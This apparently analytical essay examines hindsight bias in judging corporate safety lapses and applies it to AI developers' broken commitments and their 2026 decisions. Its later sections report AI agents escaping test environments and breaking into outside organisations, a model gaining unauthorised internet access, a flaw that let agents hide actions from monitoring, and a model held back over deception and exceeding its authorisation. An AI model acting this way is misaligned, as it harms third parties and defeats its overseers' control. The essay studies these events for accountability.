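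Accident investigators usually start from the wreck and trace its causes back step by step. Fischhoff compares this with solving a maze backwards, which hides the places where someone starting at the entrance could have got lost. Henriksen and Kaplan, in *Hindsight bias, outcome knowledge and adaptive learning*, warn medical investigators that they will miss important lessons if they simply retrace somebody else's decisions, because they won't see why those decisions made sense at the time.

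Sidney Dekker's work on drift raises the same concern. *Why people don't see hazards* (Nazaruk, 2020), an article for the oil drilling industry, quotes him as writing that options that appear to work are "better than perfect options that never get analyzed". People with a deadline choose a workable option, and years later an investigator with far more time compares it with the perfect one.

An investigator who starts from the disaster also loses sight of the other dangers that people were worried about at the time. BP's engineers at Macondo used little cement and pumped it slowly for fear of cracking the rock again. An investigator who knows about the blowout sees these choices as risks the team took with the cement. If BP had used more cement, cracked the rock and lost the well that way, an investigator would have asked why the team had ignored the obvious warning from the earlier cracks.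 Fischhoff quotes Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian who studied the American failure to anticipate the attack on Pearl Harbor and wrote that, before the event, a signal is "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings".

Workers rarely follow every rule, as Rasmussen argued, so broken ones are easy to find after an accident. Reiman and Rollenhagen (2011), in *Human and organizational biases affecting the management of safety*, point out that some investigators treat any such departure as a cause of the accident. Investigators who expect to find human error will also find it. Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher cited in the paper, calls this "What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find".

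In 1986, after the Chernobyl reactor accident, an international advisory group put most of the blame on operators who had broken rules and switched off safety systems. In 1992 the same group gave much more weight to the design of the reactor and its control rods. It had more information by then, but it had also widened the question from what the operators did wrong to what kind of reactor they were running.

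People also tend to blame other people's failures on character and their own on circumstances. Reiman and Rollenhagen discuss this habit in judgements of individual workers, but it seems just as likely to affect judgements of companies. A manager who files a report late blames a busy month, while an outsider who reads about it after an explosion sees it as typical of the company. The foreshadowing claim relies heavily on explanations by character, so its supporters should be especially careful to check whether a firm's circumstances explain the lapse equally well.

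### When nothing bad happens

Good outcomes distort judgement too. Nazaruk asks readers to rate a worker who does a job ten feet up without securing his tools and finishes without trouble, and then to rate the same worker if a two-pound hammer falls and badly injures somebody. People usually rate him more harshly in the second case, though he was just as careless in the first. Banham-Hall and Stevens likewise concluded from their study that reviewers may overlook errors in the care of patients who survive.

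Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (who both worked on the airline study with Madsen) and Matthew Cronin found that people who see a near miss as proof that the defences worked take substantially fewer precautions afterwards than people who never heard about it. Those who see it as a lucky escape take about as many precautions as people who never heard about it.

It isn't always foolish to find a near miss reassuring. If an inspector knows that one in fifty gas leaks of a certain kind leads to an explosion, more leaks mean more danger. But if nobody knows the ratio, every leak that ends harmlessly is some evidence that it is low. The mistake is to overrate how much evidence a short run of luck provides. If there have been n near misses and no accident, and each carried the same independent risk, the highest risk that the record cannot rule out at the usual 95 per cent standard is:

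r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If 300 near misses have all been harmless, the highest disaster rate compatible with that record, at 95 per cent confidence, is about 1 per cent per near miss, which is fairly reassuring. Before Challenger, 14 shuttle flights had come back with eroded seals. The same calculation for those flights gives about 19 per cent, so NASA's record was compatible with losing about one such flight in five.

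Knowing the outcome would also spoil the comparisons needed to test the foreshadowing claim if it made reviewers harsher on firms that had disasters and more lenient on those that did not. Suppose that all 200 firms in an industry have an equally borderline incident on file, and ten of them later have disasters. If reviewers who know the outcomes count the incident as a lapse at 80 per cent of the disaster firms but only 40 per cent of the others, the likelihood ratio is 2. The true ratio is 1 because the incidents were the same everywhere, so the whole signal would come from the reviewers' bias.

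### Warnings that somebody wrote down

Even allowing for hindsight bias, some warnings found after a disaster may have been visible before it. Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome can be fair evidence about a decision when the evaluator does not know what the decision-maker knew, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to hide it. This applies quite well to Volkswagen, whose staff deleted documents, and less well to Macondo, where investigators could reconstruct much of what the engineers were thinking. Fischhoff's original paper also allows that people can learn from outcomes.

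The fourth test is whether anyone wrote down the link beforehand. It is the best defence against the charge of hindsight, and the results vary widely across the corporate cases.

| Later failure | What somebody had written beforehand | How close it came |
|---|---|---|
| Prudhoe Bay leak, 2006 | A confidential legal review of 2004 on corrosion | The right hazard and the right oilfield |
| Facebook quiz app, 2014 | The FTC's 2011 complaint about apps and friends' data | The right practice at the right company |
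| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | The Baker panel's report and Carolyn Merritt's testimony, both 2007 | Similar management weaknesses, but nothing about drilling |
| Purdue's second set of offences | The 2007 rules on sales bonuses and speaking fees | Some of the right temptations, but such rules were common for drug companies |
| 737 MAX crashes, 2018 and 2019 | The 2015 clause on the heads of Boeing's certification unit | The right unit, but nothing about the aircraft |
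| San Bruno, 2010 | The NTSB's findings on a 1981 gas leak | A similar weakness, which the board called systemic only after San Bruno |
| Camp Fire, 2018 | Nothing found that linked the gas record to the power lines | The district attorney drew the link after the fire |
| Volkswagen's diesels, 2015 | Nothing found that linked them to the 1974 case | A consumer group drew the link three days after the EPA's announcement |

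In the two strongest cases, Prudhoe Bay and Facebook, the earlier document described more or less what later went wrong, so hindsight bias is not a serious objection to either. In the last two, the link exists only in documents written after the event, so hindsight may account for much of it. In the cases in between, people foresaw a problem broader than the eventual failure, and knowing the outcome tempts readers to narrow what they foresaw. Merritt, for instance, was worried about how BP managed its risks, but readers can now easily misremember her concern as being about Deepwater Horizon in particular.

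Even a dated warning shows only that its author saw a danger, not that the warning stood out from the others on managers' desks that week. Investigators read it because the disaster sent them to that file. In 2007, a PG&E employee called failure "imminent" on the line that would start the Camp Fire, but he meant a different section and later said he had exaggerated. Any large utility may have hundreds of requests like his, mostly about equipment that is still standing.

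### What reduces the bias

Telling people to ignore the outcome does very little. When Fischhoff tried it in his second experiment, the small drop in bias could easily have been chance. Kamin and Rachlinski warned some participants about hindsight before they judged the city, and the warning made no significant difference. Nazaruk quotes David Woods, another safety researcher, who also thinks neither instructions nor warnings work.

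Nazaruk considers the most effective remedy for hindsight bias to be having people imagine other ways events could have turned out. After an accident, an investigator would ask the workers what else might have gone wrong that day, and how. The Macondo team, for example, could have described how the rock might have cracked again. This brings back some of the alarms that the accident overshadowed. However, Roese (2004), in *Twisted pair*, notes that the method can backfire. If people struggle to think of alternatives, they may take the difficulty as a sign that nothing else could have happened, and their hindsight bias grows. Nazaruk's own example lists seven alternatives, but asking for two or three good ones is probably safer.

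Asking the same person for both judgements may reduce hindsight bias more than asking for one. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who knew the outcome were asked how likely it looked with hindsight, and their average answer was about 59 per cent. When then asked how likely it would have looked beforehand, they said about 49 per cent. That drop was as large as the usual gap between people who know an outcome and people who do not. People seem able to correct for hindsight to some degree when the question explicitly separates the two judgements. In Fischhoff's second experiment each student gave only one estimate, which may be why his instruction to ignore the ending had so little effect.

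The surest remedy is to keep the outcome from the person judging, as experimenters do with their comparison groups. A reviewer could read the files of a company and others like it, with names removed and nothing after a certain date, and rate the lapses in each. This would be hard now for Boeing or BP, which a reviewer would recognise from a few details, but it could work for the hundreds of mines and chemical plants whose accidents never made national news.

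## Who applies these histories to AI developers, and to which lapses?

No AI developer has yet had a failure as deadly as the Camp Fire or the 737 MAX crashes, so people who study these firms' small lapses do not know whether a disaster will follow. Several of them nonetheless think AI firms are going the same way as Boeing and NASA.

### The published analogies

In July 2024, just after Boeing agreed to plead guilty over the 737 MAX, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, presented the company as a warning to AI developers in *What Boeing's Negligence Reveals About Corporate Incentives*. The group thought AI executives probably mean what they say about safety, but expected them to take shortcuts as launch dates approached. It feared that shortcuts meant for one occasion would become habits.

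The group named no earlier shortcut at Boeing, so its argument was more about incentives than warning signs. It also pointed out that laws govern aviation safety but not AI safety. That is a reason to worry about AI, but it makes Boeing an odd example, because the 737 MAX went wrong under those laws.

Barkett and colleagues make a much fuller case, arguing that a laboratory can complete every safety test and review and still drift towards disaster, because the drift happens through those procedures. They identify four mechanisms in the Challenger and 737 MAX disasters and the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and they see the same four in AI laboratories.

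Boeing faced production pressure, the push to finish quickly, because of competition from Airbus. In AI, the pressure comes from rivalry between a few companies and between the United States and China. Barkett and colleagues think this pressure has reversed the burden of proof, so that anyone who wants to delay a model must show that it is dangerous, just as the booster engineers had to show that launching Challenger was dangerous the night before the launch.

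Past success creates false assurance, as it did with NASA's eroded seals. A laboratory that tests and releases a model without catastrophe may likewise conclude that the model and the tests were good enough. This makes it harder to argue for stricter tests on the next model, even though that model is more capable.

What Vaughan called structural secrecy was a problem at Three Mile Island. A relief valve stuck open, and the operators, faced with contradictory instruments, misunderstood what the reactor was doing. Staff had grown used to dealing with minor faults without reporting them. In AI laboratories, safety researchers, product teams and executives work under different incentives, and a researcher's warning may never influence the decision to release a model.

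The remaining mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight. Boeing's employees did much of the FAA's checking, and AI developers write and run their own safety tests and decide how to respond to the results.

Barkett and colleagues think AI laboratories are in a worse position than the organisations in their historical cases, because mechanisms that appeared singly in those cases now appear together. But their own accounts describe both schedule pressure and false assurance at NASA, and both commercial pressure and weak oversight at Boeing. Their evidence about AI is also fairly general. For structural secrecy they rely heavily on safety researchers who resigned in public, and such people are more likely than their colleagues to feel that their employer ignored them. Barkett and colleagues admit that the same facts would fit organisations that are learning under difficult conditions.

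Their argument poses the same problem for the foreshadowing claim as Vaughan's account of Challenger, since a laboratory that drifts while following its rules could have no recorded lapses.

Kroll and colleagues draw on many of the same disasters as Barkett and colleagues, who worry partly about models that scheme against their developers. But Kroll and colleagues reject talk of AI as a disaster in itself, and write mostly about harm from systems already in use. In one of their examples, a healthcare algorithm used the cost of patients' care to estimate how ill they were. It underestimated the needs of Black patients in America because they spend less on care for the same conditions.

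Kroll and colleagues list six lessons that organisations keep failing to learn, several of them about haste, incentives and managers who discourage bad news. One of their examples is Facebook, whose chief operating officer named her conference room "Only Good News". In AI companies, they point to staff targets that reward releases and to safety reviews that cannot stop a release.

Kroll and colleagues also describe a promise that technology companies do keep. Many set a limit in advance on how often an online service may fail, and once a team has used up this "error budget", the company can delay new features. Executives can usually override the limit, but engineers expect a written review if they do. Kroll and colleagues think this works because reliability is in a company's long-term business interest. Where safety is not in that interest, they think regulators have to supply the pressure.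 A developer's willingness to delay features to keep its services running is therefore little evidence of whether it would hold back a profitable model for safety's sake.

### California's case against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth and speed ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

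The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes the more specific allegation that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the testing environment and were misusing other organisations' resources. If Bonta can prove this, it would be a closer precursor than almost anything in the corporate histories, because it involved the same hazard in the same part of the company only a few weeks earlier. But he made his claim about OpenAI's culture after the attack, and no court has tested it.

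OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The company is in effect asking to be compared with other laboratories, which is fair. Anthropic said in July that its Claude models had escaped their testing environments and got into three outside organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. If several laboratories failed similarly, OpenAI's culture explains less of the failure, just as BP's culture explained less of the Deepwater Horizon disaster once Transocean's and Halliburton's mistakes came to light.

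Nobody can complete the comparison, though. KQED pointed out soon after the attack that other developers might have had similar incidents without disclosing them.

### The lapses on record

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, the major American AI companies promised world leaders that they would follow their published safety frameworks. Since January 2026, a Californian law, SB 53, has also required large developers to publish such a framework and follow it. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for a watchdog called the Midas Project that tracks these policies, describes what critics regard as failures to do so. The article covers every row of the table below except the last, which is California's allegation.

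| Date | Promise or rule | What happened | Developer's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | xAI was to publish a safety framework | It published a draft made up largely of placeholders, and a fuller version six months late | Gallagher reports none |
| August 2025 | xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK | A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9% | The limit did not apply to a model designed for coding |
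| Around the end of 2025 | Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 and had a detailed voluntary policy | It wrote a separate, much thinner framework to satisfy the law | Gallagher reports none |
| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI required extra safeguards for models with High cybersecurity capability | It released GPT-5.3-Codex, allegedly without some of them | The framework's wording was ambiguous, and the safeguards were not needed for this model |
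| 12 February 2026 | Google would run new evaluations after a material increase in performance | It released an updated Deep Think and pointed to evaluations of an older model | Deep Think ran on the older model, and extra evaluations had found it safe |
| Mid-2026 | OpenAI had assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict control | It allegedly missed signs that agents had escaped | Every major laboratory faces this challenge |

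xAI's release of Grok Code Fast 1 is the plainest breach. The company had set a number itself and released a model well above it within a week. Gallagher doubts the excuse about coding, since a model that writes and runs code on its own may do more damage by lying than a chatbot would. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, just inside the limit at 49 per cent. (Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", but she must mean the share of lies.) A score so close to the limit may look suspicious, but a single score can't show that anyone aimed for it.

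The Google example depends on an inference. Deep Think scored 84.6 per cent on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, the model Google said it ran on. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, and Gallagher concluded that Deep Think had probably already been running on the new model. Even if she is right, the lapse may have been in what Google published rather than what it tested, because Google says it ran additional evaluations before the launch.

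Anthropic broke no promise by writing a second framework, but Gallagher considers this the most important case because Anthropic had the strongest voluntary policy and chose to be legally bound by a weaker one. In February 2026 it also dropped its voluntary commitment to pause development. Most lawyers would probably have advised a client to limit its legal duties, so the second framework is only modest evidence about how Anthropic would behave under pressure.

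The OpenAI dispute is over one phrase in the company's framework. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. The Midas Project said this should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model works against its developers, for example by sabotaging research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI answered that it needed these safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not do (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Critics who had read the framework told Nolan or wrote publicly that its wording was clear enough.

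In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI said it lacked robust evaluations for "long-range autonomy" and had relied on substitutes. The Midas Project said OpenAI's previous, less capable model had already led the world on tests of autonomous work. California's attorney general would not say whether he was investigating, and his eventual lawsuit relies on unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53.

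Another admission in the system card may matter more than the disputed phrase. OpenAI wrote that its own internal use of models with High cybersecurity capability could be risky. It had been monitoring that use for five months, but only asynchronously, which was too late to block harm. OpenAI accepted that this would not be adequate for a formal report on its safeguards against such risks.

According to the account Bonta attributes to OpenAI, the company learned of its agents' July attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The system card's admission five months earlier therefore described a weakness similar to the one behind the attack. The match is not exact, because the card dealt with employees' use of a coding tool, while the July agents ran on experimental models from which OpenAI had removed some protections.

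Critics' lists often include complaints that are not lapses. *Artificial Guarantees*, the campaign group ControlAI's collection of "promises broken" by AI companies, contrasts OpenAI's support for regulation with its lobbying to weaken European rules. But a company can support regulation and oppose a particular rule without breaking a promise. According to ControlAI, Anthropic said it would not work to advance the state of the art, then released a model that it said "raises the industry bar for intelligence". This is closer to a real breach, though how close depends on the exact wording of the original statement.

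### How developers score

Two projects have graded developers uniformly, which is fairer than collecting their worst moments. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They answered these using only what each company had itself published by the end of 2024.

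In the final version of the paper, Wang and colleagues report an average score of 52 per cent. OpenAI had the highest, 83 per cent, and Apple the lowest, 13 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a trained model. They averaged 17 per cent there, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so these figures do not show that the companies broke half their promises. Except on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish such evidence, and a careful company might well not disclose how it guards its model weights. Some of the 16 also build few models of their own, so they had little to guard. The study's most useful finding may be that the government set up no system for checking compliance, because this explains why researchers had to infer the companies' conduct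 from web pages.

For the Future of Life Institute's broader *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. The table shows overall grades and scores out of about four, grades from the previous edition in December 2025, and results for two of the six areas.

| Company | Overall | Previous grade | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
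|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | Not graded | F | F |

Existential safety here means preparing for a catastrophic loss of control over AI. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause if their models came close to danger thresholds.

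The grades are partly subjective. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk, and that several reviewers are known for similar concerns. One reviewer founded Encode, an advocacy group whose lawyer also criticised OpenAI's defence of GPT-5.3-Codex, so the industry's critics are not entirely independent of one another. Four of the nine companies, including all three that failed, did not answer the institute's survey. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that let others download and modify their models.

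Neither set of grades predicted the summer's incidents. OpenAI scored best on the White House commitments and Anthropic scored best in the Safety Index, yet both had models that broke into other organisations. Both scorecards give credit for disclosure, and companies that disclose more may also be more likely to report their own incidents, so the top scorers were not necessarily the most dangerous. The reviewers' written advice was more useful than their grades. Drawing on evidence gathered before the July attack, they urged OpenAI to evaluate the risks of using its models internally before broad internal use.

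### Reasons to doubt the comparison

AI developers, unlike Boeing, have mostly written their own rules, so a company that makes no commitments has none to breach. The Safety Index's reviewers advised DeepSeek and Mistral to publish full safety frameworks, so neither could appear in the table of lapses for breaching one. xAI appears there partly because it committed to a specific number. Counting lapses would therefore make some of the lowest-graded companies look better than they should.

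SB 53 narrows the gap between AI developers and companies like Boeing, but not by much. The Midas Project's founder told Nolan that the law amounts to adopting "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and being honest about it. Gallagher puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, which is trivial for companies of this size. The law may even reduce the number of lapses on record, because a developer that faces penalties for breaking its own policy has a reason to write a vaguer one. In August 2026 OpenAI itself asked California, according to Engadget, to extend the law to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, the stage at which its agents had escaped.

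AI's hazards are also harder to measure. PG&E's engineers could have learned that a worn hook was close to breaking by measuring its groove. No comparable measurement would have settled whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed the disputed safeguards. Barkett and colleagues think this makes their concern more serious, since nobody can correct a fault they cannot see. They may be right, but without such a measurement outsiders also can't easily tell a careless omission from a reasonable judgement.

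Barkett and colleagues describe the leading laboratories as "adolescent", with none much more than a decade old, and see their youth as another reason for concern. Being young also means they have only a short record to judge them by, but Google and Meta are older companies with long histories. Meta's alleged breach of its privacy order, when it was still called Facebook, is better evidence of how it treats burdensome promises than a missed deadline would be, though it concerns a different hazard and probably different staff.

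AI laboratories also talk about their risks far more openly than Boeing or PG&E did. OpenAI published the weakness in its monitoring, while PG&E's knowledge of its worn hooks stayed in its files until after the fire. This openness helps outsiders and is some evidence against concealment like Volkswagen's. It is weaker evidence that a company will act on what it knows, since NASA openly documented the damage to the shuttle's seals and kept flying.

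## How can AI developers' lapses be read without hindsight?

Until 2026, AI developers had rarely had to choose between safety and something valuable to them, so there were few such choices to compare with their small lapses. OpenAI and Anthropic have since made several in public. Outsiders can now ask whether the earlier lapses foreshadowed those choices, though it is easy to read too much or too little into the lapses.

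### How the record misleads

Comparing an AI developer with Boeing or NASA implies that its lapses will also end in disaster. Barkett and colleagues call the present "the pre-disaster period of AI development", but nobody can know that a period comes before a disaster until the disaster happens. They partly concede this when they write that the full evidence for their theory exists only after the failure it predicts. The choice of company also matters. Chevron, like BP, had a long list of safety violations, but it had no blowout like Deepwater Horizon, so a late safety report looks much less ominous next to Chevron's record than next to BP's.

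In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, and since then people have reread earlier lapses as warnings. OpenAI's February admission about its slow monitoring, for example, now looks more important than the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex's safeguards, but at the time critics focused on the safeguards.

Companies have reread their own records too. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, point out that Anthropic noticed its break-ins only months after they happened, when it went back through its records following OpenAI's announcement. The search was worth doing because it uncovered real events, but it also shows that the number of incidents on a company's record depends on how hard the company has looked. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after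 security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has reviewed its models' activity broadly since July and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

The opposite mistake is to treat years without a known incident as proof of safety. Barkett and colleagues want developers to treat successful releases as "precedent rather than proof" and to require separate safety evidence for each more capable model. A record may also look clean only because nobody noticed the trouble, as with Anthropic's break-ins.

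### The costly decisions of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate. The July disclosures cannot have prompted this, since they came about five months later. Anthropic was freeing itself from a commitment to hold back models, not refusing to hold back a particular one. The change had little downside for the company at the time and spared it a later choice between an expensive delay and a broken promise.

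OpenAI's pauses came after something had gone wrong. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August the company paused training of its frontier models and moved resources to safety because an unreleased model had escaped its test environment. By then the attack on Hugging Face was public. In September OpenAI paused again, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. It used teams of AI agents to try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. It disclosed this on 23 October.

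OpenAI said in its 30 November statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, that the September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. That is plausible, although the pause can't have lasted more than a month. It is unclear how much safer the company was when it resumed. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

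The strongest point in OpenAI's favour is its decision in late September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to launch the model in October, and observers expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at tasks without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026). The model had missed OpenAI's safety standards, according to a New York Times report cited in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what work it had done. OpenAI acted on its own tests, before the model could harm any customer.

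However, OpenAI made this decision in public view. The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws* reports that agents built on OpenAI's models had by then accessed American government websites and an Australian health database without permission. Two days after OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI and other developers. Releasing a model known to exceed its instructions might have cost OpenAI more than shelving it, especially since the company could still sell GPT-6 Astra, which it had launched earlier that month.

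On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed pretraining its next one from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage of training. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company will use the extra six weeks to move technical staff to safety and security work. It will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay.

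Anthropic had gone public eleven days earlier and had new shareholders to please, which makes the delay more impressive. But the delay is limited, because smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic has said it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. The company had also kept releasing models during the autumn. No new incident prompted the delay, but Anthropic had disclosed its own break-ins four months before.

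| Decision in 2026 | What had already happened | Cost to the developer | Would its earlier small lapses have predicted it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February: Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | No break-in that anyone had disclosed | Little at the time | Partly |
| August: OpenAI pauses training | A break-in, already public | Delayed training | No |
| September: OpenAI pauses training again | A model had gained internet access | At most a month of training | No |
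| September: OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in its own tests, after public incidents | A release planned for October | No, rather the opposite |
| November: Anthropic delays pretraining and pauses releases | No new incident, according to Anthropic | At least six weeks, and delayed sales | No |

Someone who judged OpenAI in June by its release of GPT-5.3-Codex would have expected it to interpret its rules in favour of releasing a model. Three months later it held one back. What happened in July may well have changed the company, but the prediction would then have had to be that OpenAI would release its models unless something went badly wrong first, and nobody seems to have written down that condition in June.

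The prediction was more accurate for Anthropic in February. Around the end of 2025, the company had written a thin framework to satisfy California law, so an observer could have guessed that it wanted fewer binding obligations. Two months later, it dropped the pledge. But the observer would not have guessed that it would delay its next model in November.

All the decisions in favour of safety came after July, when journalists, regulators and customers were watching. The only decision made in a quiet period went against safety. That fits the suspicion that developers are careful mainly under scrutiny, but it is one decision by one company.

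In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) admits many mistakes but says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. In a critical commentary, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. Neither counts the cases, so it is hard to say who is closer to the truth.

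### Learning or drifting?

Barkett and colleagues propose a way to tell a company that is learning from one that is drifting, without waiting for a disaster. Both will revise their safety frameworks, but the timing and direction of the revisions should differ. A learning company revises its rules after new safety information, such as a test result or an incident, and should end up with stricter or better qualified thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A drifting company revises them after competitive events, such as a rival's release. Its wording becomes more permissive, and clauses that let it adjust to competitors become more entrenched.

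To apply the test, a researcher would collect every published version of each framework, judge the direction of each change, and compare the dates of the changes with lists of safety incidents and rivals' moves. Barkett and colleagues would add what departing safety researchers said to the same timeline. They call the test only partial and have not carried it out.

By this test, OpenAI's pauses look like learning, since each followed a safety failure. The same logic applies even though a pause is not a revision of a written rule. Anthropic's February revision looks more like drift, because a company that drops a pledge to act alone is probably thinking about what its rivals will do.

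Rivals release models so often that almost any revision will come soon after a release. Suppose that on 80 per cent of days, some rival has released an important model within the past month. Then about 80 per cent of revisions will come within a month after such a release, even if the company ignores its rivals. Only a share well above 80 per cent would point to drift.

Barkett and colleagues also assume that competition loosens rules, but Amodei describes the opposite effect. When people he has recruited turn down other AI companies, he asks them to tell those companies which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he says the companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that on 12 September 2026 the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one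 another. They were plainly responding to rivals, in this case by favouring caution.

Some events belong on both lists. OpenAI's disclosure in July was both news about a rival and the safety information that led Anthropic to discover its own break-ins. A company may also have a good reason to loosen a rule, such as tests showing that it had overrated a danger. The test is clearest when a company loosens its rules soon after a rival's move, with no safety finding to explain it, or tightens them soon after an incident. Most revisions will probably be harder to classify.

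### What developers changed, and what they announced

The direction of the changes is now much better documented than their timing. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected 43 versions of twelve developers' published safety frameworks. Seven developers had at least two labelled versions, giving twelve pairs of consecutive versions. Across these pairs, Zhu traced 710 commitments and recorded whether each stayed the same, became stronger or weaker, disappeared, or moved to another document. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered at least one of six features, such as the threshold that triggers a commitment, who must act, or how strong the obligation is.

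Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post, would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. Some accounts said so clearly. Others mentioned only the general type of commitment that had changed, and some left the change out. This gives two rates:

Strict rate = (changes left out + changes only partly announced) ÷ all material changes

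Lenient rate = changes left out ÷ all material changes

Across the eight revisions for which the developer published an account, 252 of 392 material changes (64 per cent) were not clearly announced. This strict rate includes the third of changes that the developer hinted at but left readers to find. The lenient rate, which counts those changes as announced, was 30 per cent. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so neither rate can be calculated for it.

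| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Not clearly announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 (February 2026) | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
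| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 | No account |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account |

(Two smaller xAI revisions are left out of the table.)

Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 per cent) weakened, removed or relocated them. That share excludes 173 commitments that developers added, and including them lowers it to just under half. Counting can't settle which figure is fairer, because a new promise to publish a report may matter much less than an old promise to stop training.

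Some of the changes are easy to miss. Google DeepMind once set a threshold at AI "substantially accelerating" research compared with 2020–2024 rates, and gave a doubling as an example. The next version dropped the example and the dates, leaving only "historical rates", while DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

Anthropic's February revision was its largest. The company explained at length why it was loosening its unilateral commitments, the change that attracted the most criticism. But it did not clearly announce 58 of the 86 material changes, including the removal of a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic publishes a marked-up copy showing every edit for most of its revisions, but not for the February one.

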